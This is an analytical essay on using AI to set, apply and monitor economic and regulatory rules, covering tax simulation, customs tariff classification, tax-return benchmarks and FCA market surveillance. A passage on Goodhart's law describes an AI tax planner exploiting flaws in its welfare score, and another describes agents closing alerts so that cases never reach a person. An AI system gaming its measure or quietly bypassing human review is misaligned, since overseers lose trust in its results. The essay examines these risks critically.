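In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in data collected under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adapt. Suppose 5 per cent of cardholders pay late when the late fee is $30. An agency that cuts the fee to $10 can't assume the figure will stay at 5 per cent, since some people were paying on time to avoid the $30 fee.

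Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its simulated workers adapt to every new tax. This is a real advantage over projecting old data forward. But the workers choose only among the actions in the program, according to preferences that the researchers set. They can't, for example, emigrate or set up a company to hold their coins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the similar point that the ranking of tax schedules depends on nobody responding in ways the model leaves out.

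LLMs can at least draw on what people have written about emigrating and setting up companies. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests that the critique applies less to such agents, if it applies at all. It proposes tuning the agents' prompts on one set of human data and testing them on a different but related set. That is good practice, but according to the paper, success depends on "stable behavioral relationships", which a big reform may disrupt.

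In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a real policy, China's income tax cut of October 2018, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. They had the models choose how much each of 1,060 urban households would spend from September to December, once with the cut and once without. The cut was worth an average of 221 yuan per household over that period. They then compared the language models with a standard economic model of a rational household.

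| Model of the household | Average error in annual spending (yuan) | Predicted effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational household | 53,128 | +250 |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 53,990 | +503 |
| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 51,312 | −904 |

The larger language model had the smallest error, but it predicted that households that gained 221 yuan from the tax cut would reduce their spending by 904 yuan. A reduction four times the size of the gain is hard to believe, though Li and colleagues have no causal estimate of the tax cut's actual effect, so all three predictions may be wrong. The typical error is more than 200 times the gain, so a low error on annual spending is weak evidence that a model has the tax cut's effect right. Assuming that every household would spend the same as before gave an error of 52,421 yuan, which is lower than the rational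 model's and only slightly higher than the best language model's.

A government relying on such a simulation should therefore ask how well it predicted the effects of past changes. Many researchers skip even basic checks. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated people, 15 of which relied only on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour was realistic. Hullman, Broska and colleagues note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that there is little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones.

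Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop measuring well once someone makes it a target, and it applies to the welfare measure itself. Taxpayers are one cause of this. In the AI Economist, for example, high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The planner's tax schedule still outperformed the alternatives, probably because the planner had trained against workers who did this.

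The planner can also exploit flaws in the measure it is scored on. Equality times productivity includes coins but not hours worked, so a tax schedule that makes everyone work twice as long for the same coins gets the same score. The problem would be worse with real data, because a government sees only reported incomes. A tax that drove the rich to hide their money would appear to make the country more equal. An official might notice this, but an AI system that compares billions of designs has many chances to find such a flaw and isn't penalized for using it.

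### Dispersed knowledge

Even an unbiased simulation needs data. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority could collect the data that matter most, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. This knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together things whose differences matter. Prices make it unnecessary to collect this knowledge centrally. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

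Hayek was arguing against central planning, and a government that sets a tax rate still leaves most decisions to the people directly involved. His argument applies more strongly to detailed rules. A cap on late fees, for example, sets the same limit for every bank, including a small lender whose customers would accept a high late fee in return for lower interest.

*Artificial Regulation* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, accepts that regulators can't be certain whether a rule will work, so they rely on rules of thumb and regulate too much in some places and too little in others. The paper suggests that AI may help by predicting the effects of rules more reliably and identifying changes to make to existing ones.

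Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain how AI might do this. It can turn know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into data, and it can process far more data than any head office could. They suggest that Walmart's headquarters, with its detailed sales data, can now know more about a shop's surplus stock than the local shopkeeper. In their model of a firm with N local managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

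λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, K is the number of local operations that head office can process, and α is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could achieve without head office. With 100 managers, a K of 20 and an α of 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value about sixfold. If AI lets head office process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

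Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that knowledge can also flow the other way. A café owner with a good AI system could forecast demand as well as a chain's head office does, and so might not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubted that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek. That doubt seems right, because who should own a café's ovens is a different question from whether a regulator can set good rules.

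At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a column that Khaleej Times reprinted, took Hayek's argument to imply that not even an all-powerful LLM could deal with dispersed knowledge. This looks too strong, because booking systems now record much of what Hayek's shipper knew. AI helps least where nobody has recorded the knowledge, or where people haven't yet faced the choice that would reveal it. For example, a bank's accounts show which customers pay late, but not which of them would accept higher interest in exchange for a lower fee. The bank may have to offer them that choice to find out.

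### Choosing the weights

Even if AI overcame all of this and could forecast the effects of any tax perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much each person's gains and losses count. For example, a country with a poorer half and a richer half might be choosing between two taxes that pay for benefits.

| | 20% tax | 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of the poorer half, after tax and benefits | €20,000 | €24,000 |
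| Average income of the richer half, after tax and benefits | €60,000 | €50,000 |
| Score if both halves count equally | 80,000 | 74,000 |
| Score if the poorer half counts three times as much | 120,000 | 122,000 |

Both scores use the same forecasts, but the 20 per cent tax scores best with equal weights and the 40 per cent tax scores best with three-to-one weights. The higher tax gives each poorer person €4,000 and costs each richer person €10,000. It therefore scores better only if the poorer half counts more than 2.5 times as much as the richer half, and forecasts cannot establish whether that weight is too high.

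The AI Economist's goal, equality multiplied by productivity, implicitly gives some people's income more weight than others', although it looks like a neutral compromise. In a large population with two equal halves, the equality score is one half plus the poorer half's share of total income. Multiplying this by total income gives 1.5 times the poorer half's income plus 0.5 times the richer half's, so the poorer half's income counts three times as much. The goal would therefore select the 40 per cent tax.

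The ranking of the tax policies compared with the AI Economist also depended on the measure. Saez's rates always scored higher than the US federal rates on the utility measure, but the federal rates often scored higher on equality times productivity.

### Letting people vote on the rule

To try to avoid writing down a welfare formula, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI system to find the rule that most people would vote for (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*). They used a four-player game in which one player often starts out richer than the others. In each of ten rounds, the players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among them.

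Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers tested three standard rules:

- A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone 4.4 coins, whatever they put in.
- A libertarian rule pays in proportion to coins contributed, so the rich player gets 8 and the others 3.2 each.
- A liberal egalitarian rule pays according to the share of their own coins that players contributed, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5 each.

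Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, players can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example above gets back half of what they put in, and rich players in the experiment were reluctant to contribute.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted, then had the AI search for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New players then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted in a final round. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. At the highest level of inequality, it got 47 per cent against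 the liberal egalitarian rule, so neither was clearly preferred. The AI's rule was also broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

The researchers trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the former players' by 63 per cent to 37.

The researchers trained a second version on simulated players who maximised their own winnings, as the AI Economist's workers do. When players started out unequal, this version paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer ones lost out too. Overall, 57 per cent of players preferred the version trained on human behaviour. Both versions had the same method and goal, so the second produced a worse rule because its simulated players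 didn't respond as real people do.

A vote is a better guide to what people want than a formula that a few researchers chose. A vote on a real tax would be harder to hold, because voters can't live through ten rounds of each option first. Someone also still has to choose how much weight each person's preferences get. DeepMind's researchers gave each player one vote and let the majority win, which can hurt the minority. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers elect their planner, two of them kept voting each other into office and left the third about a quarter worse off.

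## Can AI apply a rule correctly to each transaction?

Someone has to apply a rule to every parcel, payment or tax return it covers. There are two main ways to automate this. In rules as code, people translate the law into a program that a computer runs on each case. Alternatively, an LLM reads the legal text and the facts of a case and gives a result. Customs duty shows where each has trouble. Ordinary duty is the value of the goods multiplied by a rate. The arithmetic is easy, but the rate depends on what the product is, which people can argue about for years.

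### The Santa suit

Rubie's Costume Company imports a nine-piece Santa Claus suit into the United States. "Festive articles" enter free of duty, while clothing does not. As clothing, the jacket owed 32 per cent and the trousers 28.2 per cent, according to US Trade Monitor's *Say It Ain't So Santa* (2017). If the jacket is worth $20 and the trousers $10, the duty on them is either nothing or

0.32 × $20 + 0.282 × $10 = $9.22.

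A few lines of code can calculate the duty once someone has chosen the category. The tariff's notes exclude textile "fancy dress" from the festive articles, and US courts have disagreed about what "fancy dress" means. In 2002 Rubie's Costume Company was fighting imports by its competitors and wanted customs to treat their costumes as clothing. Judge Wallach of the Court of International Trade agreed. Dictionaries defined fancy dress as the sort of costume people wear at Halloween, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes Richardson. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, reversed the ruling in *Rubie's Costume Company v. United States* (2003) and allowed flimsy costumes to be imported as festive articles.

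Rubie's later argued the opposite side as the importer of the Santa suit. In 2017 Judge Barnett held that the suit was too well made to count as festive, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in *Rubies Costume Co. v. United States* (2019).

A programmer might now add a yes-or-no question about durability. But Barnett also noted that a durable Christmas sweater may enter duty-free because it isn't fancy dress, and the program would wrongly charge duty on it. The programmer could add a question about fancy dress and define "flimsy" by fabric weight or stitches per inch. The program would then run, but the programmer would have made a legal rule that neither Congress nor the courts had adopted.

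An LLM can apply the word "flimsy" without a definition. It can read the notes and the judgments, look at a photograph of the costume, and compare it with costumes the courts have already classified. It can also handle a costume nobody foresaw. But an LLM asked about an ordinary Halloween costume in 2002 could have given either answer with respectable reasons, as the two courts did when they disagreed.

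### Writing the law as a program

Code suits laws that consist of amounts, dates and thresholds, as much of tax and benefit law does. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for such law and used it to encode French family benefits and complex sections of the US tax code. Statutes tend to state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many pages later, and Catala keeps that structure. A lawyer and a programmer could write "festive articles enter free" as the default and "textile fancy dress does not" as an exception that overrides it. They could then compare the code with the statute passage by passage.

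Catala's designers also proved that their method of translating Catala into ordinary computer code is correct. This rules out one source of error, but the people who wrote the Catala version of the statute may still have misunderstood it.

Coding a whole tax system is a big job, and the code becomes outdated. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority's program for it relied on M, a custom language from 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) calls that system fragile and hard to maintain, and describes a project with the authority to move it to modern tools. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in the United States have built only about a dozen programs that compute tax returns.

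Financial regulators have tried the approach on cross-border payments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, ran Project Mandala with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. The BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) explains that they encoded each country's sanctions checks and limits on capital flows so that software could test payments against them. In one test case, the authorities could have to be notified of a payment for securities if it passed a threshold, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. Software can check a threshold like that without judgement, but the banks stay responsible for interpreting the rules.

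In October 2024 the BIS described Mandala as a proof of concept. Fintech News Singapore reported that a second phase began in November 2025 with several new central banks, including those of France and India, and will test whether the system can handle larger volumes. So Mandala has shown that such rules can run inside a payment system, but it has not yet shown how often the system gets real payments wrong.

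Coded rules can also contain mistakes that tests don't catch. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a program for a tax case in which Alice supports her father, Bob. The law gives her an exemption of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for him. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, which also comes to $4,000, so it passed the test. If a programmer fixed only the double count, Alice would lose $2,000 of her exemption. The program would also give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants. Such errors also occur outside tests, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrongly coded rule to calculate welfare debts.

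### LLMs and the tariff

Every traded product needs a tariff code. The first six digits are international and identify one of 5,612 subheadings, and the United States adds four more digits. In *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's international business, tested AI systems on 632 products from an online marketplace. The best was an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5, a search tool and product photographs. It got all ten digits right for 46.8 per cent of products, while human experts scored 95 per cent. The agent did better on the broader categories, getting the first two digits right for 82 per cent of products and the first six for 62 per cent.

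Models without tools often gave codes that were out of date or didn't exist, while agents mostly gave real codes that belonged to another product. The agents overlooked exceptions, or treated silicone as rubber when the tariff treats it as plastic. When the researchers gave the best agent the experts' written rules for applying the tariff, its score fell to 43.8 per cent.

Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested models on 200 US customs rulings. GPT-5 got all ten digits of the tariff code right for 25 per cent of them, and a smaller model that they had trained on about 18,000 other rulings did so for 40 per cent. These are hard cases, because importers seldom request rulings on simple goods such as plain T-shirts. Both tests used models from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

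Developers can easily stop a model from inventing HS codes. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had small language models choose one digit at a time and blocked every digit that couldn't lead to a real code. This guarantees that the code exists, but it may be the wrong one for the product.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with Chinese customs staff, in which an LLM classifies products in fixed stages. The LLM lists the product's material, form and use, finds about forty possible headings, discards those that the tariff's notes rule out, and quotes the notes that support its final choice. Its six-digit codes matched the answer key for 64.2 per cent of Yang and colleagues' 632 products.

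An expert then reviewed the 226 mismatches, with another LLM giving a first opinion on each:

| Expert's view of the mismatch | Products |
|---|---|
| The system's code was better supported | 96 |
| The answer key's code was better supported | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the key was faulty | 13 |

On this count the system was clearly wrong on 34 of the 632 products, about 5 per cent. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the products where the system and the key agreed, and both could have been wrong. The 83 disputed products, about one in eight, matter more for delegation. They had no agreed answer, so someone with legal authority would have to choose one.

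The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at a similar task in export control, where officials decide which controls cover a product. In its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, Claude Opus 4.8 did well on a small set of examples and identified an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph alone. IAPS says checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so the task would fail Ascher's verification test. IAPS also says no errors are acceptable, which seems too strict, since the experts in Yang and colleagues' test missed one product in twenty.

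### LLMs and tax returns

Bock and colleagues, who work at a tax software company, gave models all the facts needed for 51 fairly simple US tax returns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 32 per cent of returns fully correct. A common mistake was to multiply the income in each tax bracket by its rate, when the instructions require people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to use a printed table. For one taxpayer with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 instead of the table's $2,792, an error that a programmer would need to fix only once in ordinary software.

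Newer models do much better. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 individual tax returns with some facts missing, so the agent has to notice the gaps and ask a simulated taxpayer about them.

| Test | Best score with partial credit | Best share fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues, 51 returns | 81% of lines | 32% |
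| Vals AI, 193 questions | 78% of weighted points | 49% |
| DAPLab, 55 returns | 92% of key fields | 64% |

The tests differ too much to measure the rate of progress. But the best of DAPLab's agents, Claude Opus 5.5, completed twice the share of returns correctly, even though the agents had to find facts that Bock and colleagues had supplied in their test.

AI systems now have more trouble with questions such as which rulings apply than with arithmetic. In Vals AI's test, the best score was 71 per cent on those questions and 88 per cent on calculations. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was about five times its average.

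None of the three tests reports scores for human accountants, so we can't tell from them whether the best models already match an ordinary tax preparer. For its answer key, DAPLab used a program of 3,142 coded rules, and an accountant had checked each rule against its legal source. The LLMs therefore have yet to match what rules as code can do on these returns.

### How errors compound

Suppose that charging duty on a parcel takes five steps: reading the description, identifying the material, choosing the heading, choosing the subheading and looking up the rate. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, the chance that all five are right is

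0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904.

So nearly one parcel in ten would contain an error, or around 570 million of the EU's 5.9 billion low-value items a year. To get 99 per cent of parcels fully right, each step would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Errors cluster in practice because one wrong figure on a tax return often makes several later lines wrong, while other returns have no errors. In Bock and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81 per cent of lines right and 32 per cent of returns fully right. If line errors were independent, only about 12 per cent of returns would be fully right, even with just ten lines each. *Realm*, a test from micro1, a company that supplies data to AI developers, checks accuracy at successive stages of a return. In April 2026 three leading models passed about half the checks on figures copied from documents, 40 per cent of those on intermediate results and 23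 per cent of those on final amounts such as the refund.

The effect of an error also depends on the rule. Under the EU's €3 duty, a wrong code can change the bill only when a parcel contains more than one kind of product. Once ordinary duties return, the same mistake could change the rate on every item. An authority that wants to delegate more can therefore write a rule under which errors matter less, though the rule will be less precise.

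### Consistency

Coded rules give the same answer for the same inputs, but LLMs may not, so two importers of identical suits could owe different amounts. Bock and colleagues ran each model four times on each tax return, and scores fell as they required more of the four runs to be correct.

Yang and colleagues took the most common answer from up to 16 runs and saw almost no improvement, so the model was probably misreading the same products each time. Different models can also share an error. Three chatbots gave a client of the accounting firm behind Rivet's *TaxBench* the same wrong answer about how New York treats a federal tax break, and the client was pricing moving trucks to leave the state as a result.

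Changing the model causes another kind of inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their LLM with a smaller one and changed nothing else, only 77.4 per cent of the six-digit codes stayed the same. They present this as evidence that the system doesn't depend on one model. For traders, it would mean new codes for 143 of the 632 products, though neither the products nor the law had changed. An upgrade from the same supplier might change fewer codes but can still make some of them worse. In Rivet's test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored five points higher than Opus 4.6 on tax calculations and 13 points lower on tax knowledge.

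An authority could reduce the problem by storing decisions. After an LLM classifies a Santa suit and an official confirms the result, ordinary software can apply the same tariff code to every identical suit until the law changes. US customs already issues binding rulings on individual products, and Rubie's asked for one before importing its suit. The LLM would then be needed only for new products, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot.

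### Combining the two

An authority can also have an LLM read the documents and have code apply the rules. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) compared several such arrangements on simulated Brazilian tax filings and measured their errors in money. A missed defect cost the legal fine multiplied by the chance of an audit, and a false alarm cost the value of the staff hours it would take up.

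With clean documents, ordinary text-recognition software and coded rules made errors worth R$108, against R$5,699 for the best AI agent. With badly scanned documents, the software misread the pages and gave the rules wrong figures, so their errors rose to R$4,937, against R$5,986 for the best agent. Another system used an AI model to transcribe each page and passed the text to the coded rules. In 54 simulated cases it cost less than a hybrid that used agents, and it cost more in none. The result should carry over to other checks that people can define exactly, which excludes judgments such as whether a costume is flimsy.

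LLMs can also help write the code. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes AI agents that translate US tax law into programs, in six tasks that range from standard deductions to retirement payments. Officials then have one program to check instead of millions of separate answers. If they spent 500 hours checking it and the program was used for five million cases, that would be about a third of a second per case. Helping to write code is probably the best use of LLMs for rules made of amounts and thresholds, provided that officials actually spend that time checking it.

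### A separate command for each situation

Both methods apply a law that people have written in general terms. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, law professors Casey and Niblett (2017) expect AI to change the form of the law itself. Lawyers distinguish rules, which are specific, from standards, which need interpretation. A shop that bars anyone without a shirt or shoes is using a rule, while one that requires "appropriate attire" is using a standard (Current Affairs, *How To Live Without Rules*, 2018). In the late-fee example, a $10 cap is a rule, and "reasonable and proportional" is a standard. The cap is easy to follow but will be wrong for some banks. The standard can fit every bank, but a bank may not learn what it means until a court decides.

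Casey and Niblett propose "micro-directives", which would combine the certainty of a rule with a standard's fit to individual cases. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". People would get the relevant command when they faced a choice. A bank might learn that it can charge a particular customer no more than $14 this month. A costume maker could upload a design and see the duty at once, whereas Rubie's needed a ruling and two court decisions.

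One objection is that people would know the commands the machine gave them but not the general law. A costume maker who is told "32 per cent" for one suit and "free" for another wouldn't know what to change in the next design. The maker could test hypothetical suits to find a pattern, but the pattern might change whenever the machine updated its predictions. A customer who paid $14 when a neighbour paid $9 couldn't tell whether the difference followed from the law or from a machine error.

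Defenders of micro-directives could reply that few people know the law now. Yuvraj and Devarakonda count more than 17,000 pages in the US tariff, and many traders rely on brokers to read it. For someone who only wants to comply, a clear command would be an improvement. But rivals, journalists and legislators can look up a published tariff and object to a line in it, even if they have never imported anything. With micro-directives, they would have to collect the commands sent to many people and work out the policy behind them.

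A more modest version would keep the published rule and use the machine only to tell each person how the rule applies to them. An importer who thought the machine was wrong could then point to the rule's text.

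## Can AI monitor more transactions than people can review?

Software can check every transaction in a large market, but people still have to investigate what it flags. Most transactions are lawful, so even accurate software can produce far more false alarms than real cases.

### How monitoring works

Spoofing is a kind of market manipulation. A trader who wants to buy a share cheaply places large orders to sell it, intending to cancel them. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to fall and start selling. The spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders.

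To catch this, a supervisor collects data on every order, cancellation and trade. A model then scores each burst of trading. The model may follow rules that people wrote, such as adding points when a trader cancels most orders within a second, or use statistical patterns from past cases. The supervisor chooses a threshold, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software raises an alert for any score above it.

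An investigator then looks at the alert and may ask the broker for the trader's messages. Many alerts end at this stage because some firms quote prices all day and cancel most of their orders for lawful reasons. The outcome goes back into the data, so the model will score similar trading higher if investigators confirm the spoofing and lower if they close the case.

### Tools in service

The FCA runs conventional surveillance software. It chose OneTick from 15 bidders as its main market surveillance system, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. OneTick looks for possible insider dealing and manipulation and monitors market disruptions in real time. The FCA receives 400 million order book messages and 53 million derivatives reports a day, and more than 8 billion transaction reports a year, according to *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), a speech by its director of market oversight.

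Firms also do some of the filtering. They must tell the FCA about trading they find suspicious, and they sent 3,806 such reports in 2025, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. That is about 15 per working day, few enough for people to read. Of these reports, 82 per cent concerned suspected insider dealing. Trading data can show that someone bought shares the day before a takeover bid, but not whether the buyer knew about the bid, so an investigator has to find that out from other evidence.

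In the United States, the brokers' regulator FINRA said in 2022 that it had begun using deep learning, a type of AI based on neural networks, to look for market manipulation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also uses AI to pick out suspicious trading. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. The article covers the US National Futures Association, which oversees derivatives firms, and the European Securities and Markets Authority. Judging these tools requires knowing how many alerts they raise and how many turn out to be real, but these sources don't give either figure.

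Customs authorities have scored shipments for decades. US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System compares cargo data with weighted rules, and officers use the scores to decide which containers to examine. Much of this is older software that doesn't resemble an AI agent.

### Pilots and plans

Machine learning has done well on past customs data. *DATE* (Sundong Kim, Yu-Che Tsai and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration with the World Customs Organization and Nigeria's customs service, tested a model on five years of import records. About 2.24 per cent of the shipments in the test were illicit. When the model chose the most suspicious 1 per cent for inspection, 92.7 per cent of those were illicit, and the chosen shipments accounted for 49.3 per cent of the revenue that inspecting everything would have recovered. The paper discusses how Nigeria might deploy the model, but these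 results come from historical records, not from officers using it at a port.

The FCA's plans for AI agents are at an earlier stage. When Rathi spoke of a first responder in June 2026, the regulator was only "exploring" the idea for data that arrive at a billion rows a day. On 19 October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervision and intervening faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

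Rathi returned to the subject at a City of London dinner three days later. He said that threats to market integrity "are as serious as I have seen them" (Lyon, 2026, *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*). He argued that if regulators responded only by writing more rules faster, they would be "chasing yesterday's market". According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), the draft speech proposed that AI agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point out gaps or worrying details to staff. Human specialists would still judge whether AI had manipulated a market and whether something threatened the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable.

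*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, makes the most detailed proposal. It describes five roles for people, from operators who use AI as a tool to observers who watch while it acts within set limits. It recommends that the FCA go as far as the fourth, "approver", where an AI agent prepares an information request or supervisory action and a supervisor authorises it. People would make all decisions on intervention and enforcement. This is the degree of delegation at which a person must approve what the AI decides, so it carries the same risk of overworked reviewers.

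Mills also wants monitoring across firms, where AI could find problems that supervisors of single firms can't. Suppose forty lenders use the same AI model and an update makes it slightly worse at spotting customers in difficulty. Each lender might see too few extra complaints to investigate, but a system that compared all forty could find the pattern.

The review is advice, and the board will decide what to adopt. But the FCA indicated at the launch that it expects to move towards this model, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. Its 2026/27 work programme is more modest. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* mentions generative AI that reviews documents and supports supervision, and PYMNTS adds that the FCA wants to use it to sort information from firms.

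Holland told the industry that AI "cannot replace judgement", but he offered no test of this claim. The FCA could test it by giving an agent old cases with the outcomes removed and comparing its conclusions with the investigators'. A current model might do well on familiar kinds of abuse. Manipulation by AI systems is harder to test because there are few past cases, so Rathi's choice of what to reserve for specialists seems sensible for now.

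### One billion transactions

Suppose a supervisor uses software to monitor a billion transactions, 0.01 per cent of which break a rule. The software catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of lawful transactions.

Violations: 1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000

Real alerts: 100,000 × 0.99 = 99,000

False positives: 999,900,000 × 0.001 = 999,900

Precision: 99,000 / (99,000 + 999,900) ≈ 9%

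There are about 1.1 million alerts, and ten of every eleven concern someone who did nothing wrong. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 183,000 hours. If the billion transactions arrive over a year and each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, the supervisor needs about 108 reviewers. If a billion arrive every day, it needs about 39,000. The FCA's billion rows a day aren't a billion separate transactions, and one alert can cover many rows, so the FCA's actual workload would be much smaller.

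Precision is low because violations are rare. Before the software runs, the odds that a transaction breaks the rule are 1 to 9,999. The software is 990 times as likely to flag a violation as it is to flag a lawful transaction (99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent), so an alert multiplies the odds by 990, to only about 1 to 10.

The Nigerian customs test shows how much the accuracy of a model's selections depends on how common violations are. Per million shipments, the model would have selected 10,000, of which about 730 would have been lawful. That is 0.07 per cent of all lawful shipments, close to the false positive rate in the example above. Yet 93 per cent of the selected shipments were illicit, mainly because violations were 224 times as common as in the example. This share was high even though the model found only about 41 per cent of the illicit shipments, compared with the 99 per cent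 assumed in the example.

The best way for the supervisor to reduce the workload is to cut false positives. The table shows what happens if they fall tenfold and the software still catches as many violations.

| | 0.1% of lawful transactions flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| False positives | 999,900 | 99,990 |
| Precision | 9% | 50% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 183,000 hours | 33,000 hours |
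| Reviewers needed for a year | 108 | 20 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By contrast, raising the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would find another 900 violations but leave precision at 9 per cent. Both improvements are useful, but only the first makes the alerts manageable.

A supervisor can also cut false positives by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. How many missed violations it should accept depends on the harm they do and the burden of investigating innocent people, so this is partly a policy choice. Mills warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA sets its tolerances carefully.

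### What a first responder could change

One way an AI agent could help with the 1.1 million alerts is by collecting the trading history, news and earlier cases for each one, so that a person needs three minutes instead of ten. This would reduce the review from 183,000 hours to about 55,000. A person would still see every alert, but may have little chance of noticing what the agent left out after only three minutes with its summary.

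Or the agent could close alerts itself. Suppose it correctly closes 95 per cent of the false positives and wrongly closes 5 per cent of the real alerts. About 144,000 alerts would remain, 65 per cent of them real, and people could review them in 24,000 hours at the original ten minutes each. But the agent would have closed 4,950 real cases. With the 1,000 that the software never flagged, the total number of missed violations would be 5,950, nearly six times as many as before.

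As A-Team Insight points out, an agent that closes an alert has more authority than one that summarises it, even if both use the same model. A rule that people must take all enforcement decisions doesn't cover closing alerts, because the case never reaches a person and nobody makes an enforcement decision. The FCA could therefore keep its promise about human judgement and still delegate most decisions *not* to act. A supervisor that lets agents close alerts can at least have staff reopen some at random. With these figures, a sample of 1,000 would take 167 hours to review and contain about five real cases.

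Supervisors seem aware that buying the tools is easier than using them well. Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) describes the difficulty of staying agile while keeping good data and governance.

### Learning from past inspections

The figures above assume that the supervisor knows how many violations the software missed. In practice, the supervisor mostly knows about violations that somebody investigated, and it uses those same violations to train the software.

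Suppose 100,000 parcels of toys and 100,000 parcels of clothing reach a border, and 10 per cent of each break a rule. Officers have always been suspicious of toys, so they open 9,000 toy parcels and 1,000 clothing parcels. They find 900 violations among the toys and 100 among the clothing. If a developer trains a model on these records and treats every unopened parcel as lawful, the violation rate will appear to be 0.9 per cent for toys and 0.1 per cent for clothing. The model will rate toys as nine times as risky, officers will open even more of them, and the next year's data will appear to confirm the rating.

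A more careful developer would train the model only on parcels that officers opened, which gives the correct 10 per cent for both. But this works only if the opened parcels resemble the unopened ones. Officers usually open parcels that look suspicious, so the true rate among the rest may be lower, or higher for a kind of fraud that officers don't know how to recognise. If they have never opened a clothing parcel, the model can only extrapolate from other goods.

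The same problem could affect market surveillance. If a model were trained on the suspicious trades that firms report to the FCA, most of its examples would be of suspected insider dealing. Insider dealing may be the most common kind of abuse, or only the kind that firms are best at noticing, and it's impossible to tell which from the reports.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

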